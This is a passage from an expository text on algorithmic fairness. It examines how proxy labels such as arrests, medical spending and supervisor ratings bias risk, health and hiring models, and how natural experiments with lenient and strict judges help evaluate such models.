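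These estimates are much less certain than those for reported crimes. The overall rates of 17% and 21% have standard errors of 5 and 7 percentage points. For sex offences, the estimated arrest rate is 5% for both groups, but standard errors of about 20 points make it almost uninformative. The method also assumes that the police are equally likely to learn of crimes with the same listed features everywhere. Other studies have found that reporting varies between neighbourhoods, which the public survey data do not identify.

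The figures also count arrests per crime, whereas a risk tool predicts whether a person will be arrested at least once. Suppose the chance of arrest for each crime is independent of the others. At arrest rates of 17% and 21% per crime, a person who commits five crimes has a 61% and a 69% chance, respectively, of being arrested at least once. The relative gap between the two groups therefore narrows as people offend more often. Converting arrest rates per crime into errors in a risk score requires data on how often people offend, which NIBRS does not provide because it does not identify offenders across incidents.

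The sensitivity analysis of COMPAS examined what would happen if police missed more white reoffenders than Black ones. These estimates do not support that assumption for violent crime, although it is more plausible for drug offenses.

### Drug offences and estimated histories

Drug use has no victim to report it, so arrests depend heavily on where and how hard police look. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Enforcement also changes quickly. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* reports that the drug arrest rate in 2024 was about half the 2019 rate. Unless drug offending also halved, a tool trained on 2019 arrests would now overpredict drug arrests, and neither year's arrests would show how many people used drugs.

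Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to estimate how such differences affect real risk scores. They sampled 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four scores for each person. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one from Virginia's pretrial instrument and one from the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, a British tool. In their first comparison, Black and white people of the same sex and a similar age, with similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence, had similar scores.

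However, people with similar arrest histories may have behaved differently, as in the earlier example of two people with two arrests each. If police make arrests for 4% of drug offences by Black men and 2% of drug offences by white men, a Black man who has committed 100 offences will have about four arrests, and a white man who has committed the same offences will have about two. A risk score that counts past arrests or convictions will then be higher for the Black man.

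To compare people by estimated conduct, Zilka and colleagues added simulated crimes to each record:

1. For each type of offence and each group by age, sex and race, they estimated an arrest rate. They used the national drug survey for drug offences and drunk driving, and the victim survey for violent and property crimes.
2. They divided the group's arrests by that rate to estimate its total number of crimes. Ten arrests at a rate of 5% imply 200 crimes.
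3. They decided what share of those crimes to assign to people who already had an arrest record, and subtracted the crimes that had led to an arrest.
4. They distributed the remaining crimes among the group's members at random, giving more to people with more arrests for the same offence.

They then rematched people on the total of recorded and simulated crimes. The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were, on average, than those of matched white people, as a percentage of each score's range.

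| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new criminal arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, new violent criminal arrest | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Virginia pretrial instrument | 2.8% | 10.7% |

The gap on the PSA's six-point scale for new arrests grew from about 0.06 points to about 0.36. The larger gap is modest for one person, but an evaluator who matched people on arrests would have missed most of it.

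The increase was smaller for the PSA's violent score than for its general score, probably because drug and drunk-driving arrests affect the general score more. The gap in the violent score still grew, which is surprising because police seem to arrest white violent offenders at least as often as Black ones. It may have grown because the violent score also counts past convictions for non-violent crimes, so drug enforcement can raise that score too.

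The simulation relies on several assumptions that Zilka and colleagues could not check. Their main results assign every estimated crime to people with an arrest record, although people who were never arrested surely committed some. They also had to assume how hidden crimes are distributed among people with a record, because no public data show this. The gap between Black and white people remained when they varied both assumptions. The results for Hispanic people were unstable, partly because the victim survey included too few Hispanic offenders to estimate their arrest rates.

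Two other weaknesses are harder to test by varying a number. The arrest rates are national, while the court records all come from one county. The drug survey gives the share of drug users whom police arrested, not the share of drug offences that led to an arrest, so for drugs the "crimes" in step 2 are closer to a count of users. The study makes a good case that matching on arrests can hide a racial gap, but the table's estimates of the gap's size are rough. They also apply to people with similar estimated pasts, who may not be equally likely to offend in future.

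Few other studies have attempted this. Liu and colleagues point out that criminologists have long known about the gap between arrests and offending, citing work from 1967. Yet Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that most tests of risk tools for racial bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. They found extensive research on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime, but little on how much bias those differences create in the tools.

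### Convictions and missed hearings

One response is to use convictions instead of arrests. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission did this when measuring criminal history in its proposed tool, because past arrests predicted reoffending so differently for Black and white people. The commission accepted that the change made the tool less accurate overall.

Using convictions instead of arrests filters out some mistaken or trivial arrests, but the data still omit crimes that police missed. If courts convict 80% of the people arrested in each of the two districts, there will be 80 convictions in A and 40 in B, and A will still look twice as dangerous. Convictions also depend on prosecutors, plea bargains and courts, and Zilka and colleagues expect racial disparities to affect this stage too.

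*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, recommends trusting studies more when their outcomes depend less on policing, such as missed court hearings and breaches of parole conditions. This is sensible for missed hearings, because the court knows who failed to attend even if judges differ in how they respond. It is less convincing for parole, since officers who supervise people more closely will notice more breaches. Neither outcome measures crime, so a court concerned with danger to the public would be replacing arrests, a poor measure of crime, with a better measure of something else.

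### Prediction from an unequal past

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that more accurate records can address only part of the problem. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If an event happened more often to Black people in the data, an accurate model will predict it more often for them, and so will a judge relying on experience.

Mayson distinguishes two reasons for a racial gap in arrests. Police may arrest one group more often for the same conduct, which she calls distortion, or the groups may commit a crime at different rates. If the data are distorted, she argues, developers should find a better outcome to predict, and if there isn't one, the state should not use the prediction to justify detention. Better data will not remove a gap that comes from different crime rates, and lowering one group's scores would then mean missing more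 crimes, many of them against people in the same communities. Mayson attributes such differences to segregation and poverty, not to any innate tendency, and argues that courts should respond to high risk with support where they can.

The evidence on drugs and violence fits this distinction fairly well. Marijuana arrest records are clearly distorted, because arrests differ by race much more than use does. For robbery, Mayson calculates that the 2017 arrest rate was about seven times as high among Black Americans as among white Americans. But a greater readiness to arrest Black robbers is unlikely to explain this gap, since police in the 16 NIBRS states made arrests in 19% of the reported robberies by Black offenders and 36% of those by white offenders. Mayson takes no position on whether rates of violent offending differ. Distorted records and differences in offending can also occur together.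 In Tennessee, low arrest rates in Memphis hide part of whatever difference in offending exists.

One remedy Mayson suggests is letting an algorithm take race into account, so that it can give the same arrests less weight for Black defendants. She once worked as a public defender in New Orleans, where, she writes, police arrested Black men so often that three past arrests revealed little about a Black man but a great deal about a white man. Her remedy works if the outcome the algorithm predicts is measured reasonably accurately. But if that outcome is any new arrest, adding race could raise a Black man's score, just as adding the neighbourhood can, because police are still more likely to arrest him again.

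*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, by Ignacio Cofone and Warut Khern-am-nuai, is more optimistic. It responds to critics who say that forcing a model to treat racial groups more equally makes it less accurate and therefore endangers the public. The paper argues that these critics measure accuracy against rearrest, and that a model that predicts rearrest less well may predict crime equally well or better.

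This is logically correct, but whether it happens depends on the offence. For drug crime, lowering Black defendants' scores would probably bring them closer to actual conduct. For violent crime, the comparisons with incident reports and victim surveys give no general reason to expect an improvement. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. That is hard to dispute for crime as a whole, because no source covers all crime. For violent crime, though, victims' descriptions of offenders match arrests, which is evidence that policing alone does not explain the racial gap in arrests.

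They also estimate that COMPAS scores are 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants than for other defendants with the same recorded characteristics, including criminal history. Zilka and colleagues' results suggest caution about that figure, because people with the same recorded history may have behaved differently. If the history is mostly drug arrests, the gap in scores between Black defendants and other defendants with the same conduct is probably larger.

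## Spending compared with illness, and ratings compared with work done

The clearest measured case of a misleading proxy comes from medicine, because hospitals can examine their patients, while criminologists depend on what victims and offenders choose to tell interviewers. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score, made by Optum, that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health organisations apply such scores to about 200 million people a year.

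### A score that predicted spending accurately

The extra care, which includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments, is expensive, so health systems want to give it to the patients with the greatest needs. Optum's tool predicted a patient's total medical spending in the next year from one year of insurance claims. The claims data included diagnoses, drugs and costs, but the tool did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

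Obermeyer and colleagues had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with equal scores, first on spending and then on illness.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's spending, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
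| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. An audit against recorded spending would have missed this difference, because the score was well calibrated for spending in both groups. Comparing average scores would also have missed it, because Black patients scored slightly higher on average.

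Because diagnoses depend on patients seeing a doctor, the researchers also used blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. On all five measures, Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score. Judging by earlier research, the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality. Laboratory results don't depend on a doctor's opinion, although the records contain them only for patients who were tested.

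The score failed because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the likely reasons include difficulties with transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. In a trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

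Access to care has the same effect here as police detection in the two-district example, so more accurate predictions of spending would not have helped.

### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows, for data held back from training, what share of all costs and conditions belonged to the 3% of patients each model rated highest.

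| Label used for training | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict, so a developer who tested all three on total costs would have chosen the one trained on total costs. Yet the model trained on chronic conditions found 41% more illness and was almost as good at finding avoidable costs. It also nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later got an improvement by removing predictors instead of changing the label.

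The paper's best-known figure is larger, at 46.5%. This was the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile after the researchers replaced healthier white patients there with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share had been 17.7% before the swaps. But the swaps relied on illness during the year being predicted, which no model could have as an input. The 46.5% shows how large the gap was, while the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

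Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. That is a reasonable objection to judging a tool by its scores alone, but the hospital's enrolment records give it little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

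The manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

A later method may help developers notice such a problem before they choose a label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* measures how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, this measure differed clearly between Black and white patients when risk was based on predicted costs, but not when it was based on predicted chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, it differed with either label.

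Health systems want to enrol the patients whom the programme would help most, not simply those who are most ill. They assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, but some very ill patients may gain little from a nurse who coordinates their appointments. Testing this assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, preferably in a trial.

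### Changes to health scores since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, the day after the study appeared. They asked it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* (Becker's Hospital Review). In the letter, which the Star Tribune (2019) quotes, they objected specifically to using past spending to assess current patients.

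The wider industry seems to have changed slowly. In his written testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers describe predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He wants public insurers to pay for a tool only if its developer states what it predicts and it passes a test on independent data. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests free of charge, but his advice follows from the study regardless of who does the testing.

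A California law, reproduced by FindLaw, requires risk algorithms in Medi-Cal, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to consider how ill people are relative to the care they use. The state's Department of Health Care Services has built its own tool, and the department's *About RSST* says health plans must use the tool's risk ratings from January 2027.

The tool has separate models for adverse events such as emergency visits, for social problems such as unstable housing, and for underuse of care. The underuse models flag people who are unlikely to get care they probably need, such as someone with a psychiatric diagnosis who has stopped refilling a prescription. A model trained on costs could rate the same person as low risk.

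This addresses the fault in Optum's score, but the new tool still depends on records of care. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) explains that the models use only insurance claims and eligibility data, not clinical records. Someone with undiagnosed diabetes has no diabetes claims, so the tool can't identify them as missing diabetes care. The AUCs for adults and children (0.75 to 0.94) measure how well the models predict outcomes taken from the same kind of data. DHCS also asked several health plans to compare some members' ratings with the plans' own assessments. Examining a random sample of members, including people with few or no claims, would be a stronger check.

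### The criterion problem in hiring

Employers have no equivalent of a blood test for measuring how well someone works. The criterion for a hiring test is some measure of success at work, and industrial psychologists call the difficulty of defining and measuring that success the **criterion problem**. The usual labels for hiring models are both deficient, meaning that they leave out part of the job, and contaminated, meaning that they include influences unrelated to how well someone works.

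| Label | What it leaves out | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Everything that happened after the decision | Recruiters' preferences |
| Interview scores | The work itself | Confidence, rapport with the interviewer |
| Supervisors' ratings | Work that the supervisor did not see | Friendship, prejudice, how strict the supervisor is |
| Retention | How well the person worked | Outside job offers, mistreatment by colleagues |
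| Sales | Help given to colleagues, customers' later complaints | Territory, shifts, the product |

The last three labels also exist only for people whom the employer hired.

Obermeyer and colleagues mention hiring algorithms as another likely case of label bias, but their remedy is harder to apply to hiring. Suppose one call-centre worker takes 60 calls a day and solves 70% of the callers' problems, while another takes 45 calls and solves 90%. Which worker ranks higher depends on whether they are compared by calls taken or by success rate, and they solve almost the same number of problems a day (42 and 40.5). If their supervisor rates the second worker higher because she also trains new staff, nothing in the call records shows that the rating is wrong.

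### How well supervisors agree

Researchers often test ratings by asking two supervisors to rate the same employees and calculating the correlation between their scores, called interrater reliability. It is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if their ratings are unrelated. For decades, researchers have cited a figure of about 0.52, which *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* traces to three analyses published between 1990 and 2000.

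Newer estimates are higher. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts the correlation at 0.68 for non-managerial jobs. It covers 132 samples and uses a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating the average. It found that agreement depends on the type of job, and advises against using a single average for all jobs.

If ratings follow a bell curve, two supervisors whose ratings correlate at 0.52 will put a random pair of employees in the same order about 67% of the time. At the newer figure of 0.68, they will do so about 74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Even at 0.68, a second supervisor would reverse about a quarter of the comparisons between employees in a model's training data.

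Employees and their supervisors agree even less about the employees' performance. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* found a correlation of 0.22 between their ratings across 115 samples with 37,752 people. At that correlation, the two sets of ratings would rank any two employees in the same order about 57% of the time. Employees see more of their own work than anyone else does, but they also have a reason to rate it generously.

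### The dispute over correcting for disagreement

Random errors in ratings make a hiring test look worse than it is, because no test can predict them. Psychologists often correct for this with a formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the ratings)

A test's correlation of 0.25 with ratings becomes 0.35 after correction if the ratings' reliability is 0.52, but only 0.30 if it is 0.68. A vendor that uses the older estimate, 0.52, can therefore report a higher correlation for the same test. When both measures contain errors, the formula divides the correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the comparison of employees' and supervisors' ratings, correction raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.34.

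Supporters of the correction argue that employers care about the work, not about one supervisor's opinion of it, so they should remove the errors in that opinion. Critics reply that supervisors may disagree because they have seen different parts of the job, in which case the formula treats real information as error. Researchers also disagree about whose ratings to compare. Many older studies paired an employee's direct supervisor with a more senior manager, who probably saw less of the work. In 22 samples where both raters directly supervised the employee, the average correlation between their ratings was 0.65.

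The correction can't remove a prejudice that supervisors share, and such a prejudice can make ratings look more reliable. Suppose the true quality of people's work has a standard deviation of one point, and each supervisor's rating adds an independent error of the same size. Two supervisors' ratings will then have a correlation of 0.50. Now suppose there are as many men as women and they work equally well, but both supervisors add half a point to every man's rating and subtract half a point from every woman's. The correlation between their ratings rises to 0.56, while each rating's correlation with the true quality of the work falls from 0.71 to 0.67. An employer that checked its ratings by asking a second supervisor would think the biased ones were better.

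### Ratings and measured output

Counts of work done, such as sales or items produced, provide a check on ratings that doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion. Bommer, Johnson and colleagues (1995) compared ratings with such counts in *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance*. The average correlation across 50 samples was 0.39 after correction, and they concluded that employers can't treat the two measures as interchangeable.

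A low correlation between supervisors' ratings and counts of work done doesn't show which measure is at fault. The supervisors may be prejudiced or poorly informed, or they may be giving credit for careful work that the counts omit. When the correlation is low, two models trained on the same employees, one to predict ratings and the other to predict sales, could recommend quite different applicants, and each could predict its own measure well on held-out data.

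Comparing groups also leaves it unclear how well ratings reflect work done. If prejudice were the main reason Black employees receive lower average ratings than white employees, the gap should be smaller on objective measures. Roth, Huffcutt and Bobko (2003), in *Ethnic Group Differences in Measures of Job Performance*, found that the gaps on objective measures of quality, quantity and absence were about as large as those in ratings, or somewhat larger.

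A gap in measured work as well as in ratings is evidence against the view that biased ratings explain the whole difference, but it does not show that the ratings are fair. An employer that gives Black sales staff poorer territories will lower their sales as well as their ratings, so the two measures will agree even though the staff were treated unfairly. Less training or worse shifts could have the same effect. An average across many jobs also can't show whether a particular employer's ratings are biased.

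### When a second measure settles the question

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single, precise way to measure health. Their study was convincing because it used several measures of illness that most doctors would accept, and those measures agreed. Measures of job performance agree much less, and people can reasonably differ about how much each one should count.

An employer can still copy the experiment with the three labels. It could train one model on ratings, another on output and a third on retention, using the same past employees, and then compare which applicants each model selects. The more the lists differ, the more the choice of label affects who gets a job. Even if the lists match, all three labels could share a bias.

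Better data can resolve some of these differences. A call centre can route calls to its staff at random, so nobody gets more than a fair share of difficult callers, and a sales team can rotate territories. Productivity figures collected this way are a much better check on supervisors' ratings. But the employer still has to decide whether 15 more calls a day are worth a lower success rate, and how much to value the time someone spends training new colleagues.

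## Natural experiments with lenient and strict decision-makers

Even if an employer measured performance perfectly, it would have no data on how rejected applicants would have performed, and courts and banks have the same gap in their records. But another decision-maker's records may include the missing outcomes. If a strict judge jails a certain kind of defendant before trial and a lenient judge releases the same kind, the lenient judge's records show how such defendants behave when free. The comparison is fair if chance determines which judge each defendant gets. This is roughly true in some courts, where cases go to whichever judge is on duty. Economists call this a natural experiment because it assigns people much as a lottery would, without anyone having planned it.

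### Two judges with similar cases

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. One judge releases 90% and the other 70%. The court records whether released defendants return for their hearings.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Released | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| Missed a hearing | 126 | 70 | 56 |
| Missed hearings as a share of releases | 14% | 10% | 28% |

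The two caseloads are alike, so the strict judge must have jailed about 200 people whom the lenient judge would have released. Nobody can identify them individually, but subtracting one judge's totals from the other's shows how they would have behaved as a group. The lenient judge's 200 extra releases led to 56 extra missed hearings, so 28% of such people miss court if released. That is almost three times the rate among the people the strict judge released. If the strict judge recognised these people by something not recorded in the files, a model trained on those files could predict a risk of about 10% for them.

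The subtraction works only if cases are assigned to judges at random. If the strict judge mostly sits on Saturday nights, when police bring in different people, the two caseloads will differ in their defendants as well as their judges.

The judges must also rank defendants similarly, so that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge releases. Suppose the lenient judge is stricter about domestic violence and jails 50 people whom the strict judge would release. Then 250 people go free only under the lenient judge and 50 only under the strict one, and the 56 extra missed hearings are those missed by the 250 minus those missed by the 50. If 5 of the 50 miss court, 61 of the 250 do, which is 24% instead of 28%. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider this assumption particularly unlikely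 to hold when the variation comes from different decision-makers.

Finally, the judge must affect the outcome only by releasing or jailing the defendant. But judges often set bail, and defendants who would lose money by missing a hearing have a reason to attend. If one judge sets bail where another would release the defendant without it, part of the difference in missed hearings comes from the bail.

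Even when all these assumptions hold, the comparison gives no information about the 100 people whom neither judge would release.

### Testing a model on the lenient judge's cases

The same variation can test a model. For bail decisions, *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method called **contraction**, which starts from the most lenient judge and makes that judge's decisions stricter with the model's help. In the example it would work like this:

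1. Take the 900 people whom the lenient judge released, all of whose outcomes are on file.
2. Rank them by the model's prediction of risk.
3. Starting with the riskiest, count people as jailed until only 700 remain, which matches the strict judge's release rate.
4. Count the missed hearings among the 700 and divide by all 1,000 cases.

If 50 of the 700 missed court, the rate is 5%, compared with 7% for the strict judge. No guesses about outcomes were needed, because the model only selected people to jail from those the lenient judge had released.

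Contraction can't test a release rate above the most lenient judge's, and its estimates are noisy if that judge heard few cases. It also tests the judge and the model together, because the 100 people that judge jailed stay in jail throughout. The result describes the model alone only if the model would have jailed them too.

### Bail in New York City

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to compare judges with a model. Its data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained the model on released defendants, using their charges, criminal records and ages. It predicted failure to appear, because New York law let judges consider only that risk, and had an AUC of 0.707. The paper calls failure to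 appear "crime" for convenience, so its best-known figures are easy to misread.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court, close to the 62.6% the model predicted. Judges might have known how risky these defendants were but released them anyway because they were reluctant to jail anyone. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared whom lenient and strict judges jail.

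"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" compared judges who worked at the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, defendants' recorded characteristics did not seem to vary with the judge's leniency. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more. If judges had ranked defendants' risk as the model did, all the additional people jailed would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third of them did, and the rest came from throughout the range of predicted risk.

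The researchers then used contraction to calculate what stricter judges could have achieved. The table averages the results for the four stricter groups and compares each outcome with the most lenient judges' result.

| | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in missed hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter judges' actual decisions | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Model, jailing as many extra people | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
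| Model, preventing as many missed hearings | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

These gains might be explained by the most lenient judges being unusually good at noticing risks that the files omit. If so, the people they released should miss court less often than people with similar files whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on the lenient judges' releases and used it to predict missed hearings among the stricter judges' releases. The predictions were about right on average, so the lenient judges did not seem to be better at noticing such risks.

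The paper's headline figures are larger but less reliable. If the model made every decision, the court could have 24.7% fewer missed hearings without jailing more people, or jail 41.9% fewer people without more missed hearings. But the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated their outcomes from those of released people with similar files, and selective labels make that estimate doubtful.

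The 2017 version of "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" tests how much the missing outcomes of jailed defendants matter by assuming that everyone the most lenient judges would jail would miss court if released. Under that assumption, the model would still reduce missed hearings by about 14%, which is 58.3% of the original estimated reduction. The cut in jailing would be about 18.5%. The assumption is surely too pessimistic, yet the model still does better than the judges, mainly because much of its advantage comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges released and whose outcomes are therefore recorded.

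Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions from the recorded information. Releasing defendants in the order this model suggested worked better than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever judges added from a defendant's manner or clothing, or from their own mood, seems to have made their decisions worse on average. This evidence suggests that the New York judges' impressions were mostly noise, whereas the loan officer example assumed that impressions missing from applicants' files were valuable.

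These calculations assume that judges would always follow the model. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed related methods for measuring whether people who overrule an algorithm add useful information or new mistakes.

### Judges with other aims

Releasing a defendant who is likely to miss hearings is a mistake only if the judge's aim was to prevent missed hearings. Judges may also care about violence, racial equality or what jail would do to a defendant's children. A model that predicts missed hearings could beat judges on that outcome while doing worse on the others. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias.

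They could check some of these aims. With the same number of people in jail, the model trained on missed hearings would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. A model trained on those three crimes would have cut rearrests for them by 57.3% and still led to fewer missed hearings than the judges' decisions did. These figures rely on arrests and on the same filled-in outcomes, so they are weaker evidence than the contraction results.

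The model did not use race, but it would have raised the share of jailed people who belonged to racial or ethnic minorities from 88.9% to 90.1%. The researchers report that an adjusted version could reduce racial disparities as well as missed hearings and jailing.

Judges may also have aims that the records don't capture, and these are harder to rule out. Suppose a judge releases a single mother, knowing that she may well miss a hearing, because nobody else can look after her children. If she doesn't appear, the analysis counts the release as an error in predicting risk, even though the judge may have predicted the risk accurately. Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail partly because the law gives judges a narrow task. They warn that it would be foolish to evaluate sentencing in the same way, because sentences also serve purposes, such as retribution and deterrence, that the data don't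 measure.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later found that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, as Courthouse News reports in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. That figure is a minimum, so it is compatible with the earlier finding that judges in every group ranked defendants poorly, but it supports a weaker claim about how many judges err.

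### Estimating discrimination by extrapolation

An auditor who wants to know whether an algorithm discriminates could compare Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. This requires data on how all defendants would behave, including those in jail. Leaving out the jailed defendants can hide most of the discrimination.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 white defendants and 800 of 1,000 Black defendants would attend court if released, and that an algorithm recommends jailing 160 of the white attenders (20%) and 240 of the Black attenders (30%). Judges jail 100 of those 160 and 180 of those 240, and release all the other attenders. In the records of released people, the algorithm wrongly recommends jail for 60 of 700 white attenders (8.6%) and 60 of 620 Black attenders (9.7%). The gap between the groups is about one percentage point in these records, but ten points among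 all attenders.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) address this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* by extrapolating across judges to estimate averages for all defendants, including those who were jailed. In the two-judge example, the share of released people who miss court rises from 10% when a judge releases 70% of defendants to 14% when a judge releases 90%. Extending that straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%, so 160 of the 1,000 defendants would miss court. An auditor could draw such a line for each racial group, and another for the people the algorithm recommends jailing. The auditor could use these lines together to estimate the missing error rates.

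The estimate of how many defendants would miss court if all 1,000 were released depends on the shape of the line. If the last 100 defendants behaved like the 200 before them, 154 of the 1,000 would miss court. If judges jail those 100 because the defendants are planning to flee, and 80 of them would miss court, the total is 206. The judges' records fit these totals equally well. Extrapolation is therefore much safer where some judges release almost everyone. In Kleinberg and colleagues' data, the most lenient fifth of judges still jailed 17% of defendants, although some judges in that group may have jailed fewer.

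### Screening job applicants

Employers sometimes assign applications to screeners by chance too. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Screeners rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and the company hired about one in ten of those it interviewed.

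The researchers built two models to choose whom to interview. The ordinary model predicted the chance that the company would hire an applicant after an interview, and picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The other model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is higher for applicants whose education, work history or other features are unusual in the training data. If two applicants have the same predicted chance, the model ranks the one with less evidence higher. Interviewing that applicant also adds a record that improves later predictions. Computer scientists call this **exploration**. The ordinary model gives no priority to such applicants, so it can go on undervaluing a kind of applicant the company rarely interviews, as did the lender's model that rejected 90% of applicants although all of them would have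 repaid.

Both models chose as many applicants as the screeners had.

| Who chose the applicants | Black or Hispanic share | Share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Their share of the people selected was well below that under the ordinary model and well above it under the exploring model. Part of the increase came from the exploring model's direct use of race. Without data on race, ethnicity and gender, the share it selected fell to 14%, which was still higher than the share the screeners selected.

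The hiring rates for the models are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the applicants the models selected. Li and colleagues reweighted the applicants it did interview. If someone with a certain profile had a 5% chance of an interview, each interviewed person with that profile stands for 20 applicants. This assumes that screeners did not use anything important that is missing from the data. The assumption is more believable here than in court, because screeners never met the applicants and saw little beyond standardised information. They did see some details that the data lacked, such as the name of an applicant's university, when the data gave only its rank.

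The company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and a screener at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If screeners could spot good applicants using information missing from the data, the applicants passed by strict screeners should do better in interviews than those passed by lenient ones. Li and colleagues found almost no such relationship, and in the slight trend they did find, applicants passed by lenient screeners did better. They also report that strict and lenient screeners seemed to rank applicants similarly.

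They then looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient screener. Among these applicants, the company was more likely to hire those with high scores from either model. High scorers on the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the ordinary model were less likely to be. So following the exploring model in borderline cases would probably have improved hiring rates and diversity.

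But this check covers only a narrow range of applicants. When screeners reject 95%, a lenient one may pass 6% and a strict one 4%, and comparing them reveals little about applicants whom almost no screener would pass. The estimate of 27% depends heavily on such people, because the exploring model favors unusual applicants. Li and colleagues found that everyone the models chose had a nonzero estimated chance of being picked for an interview by human screeners, so the reweighting is possible, but it may still be inaccurate.

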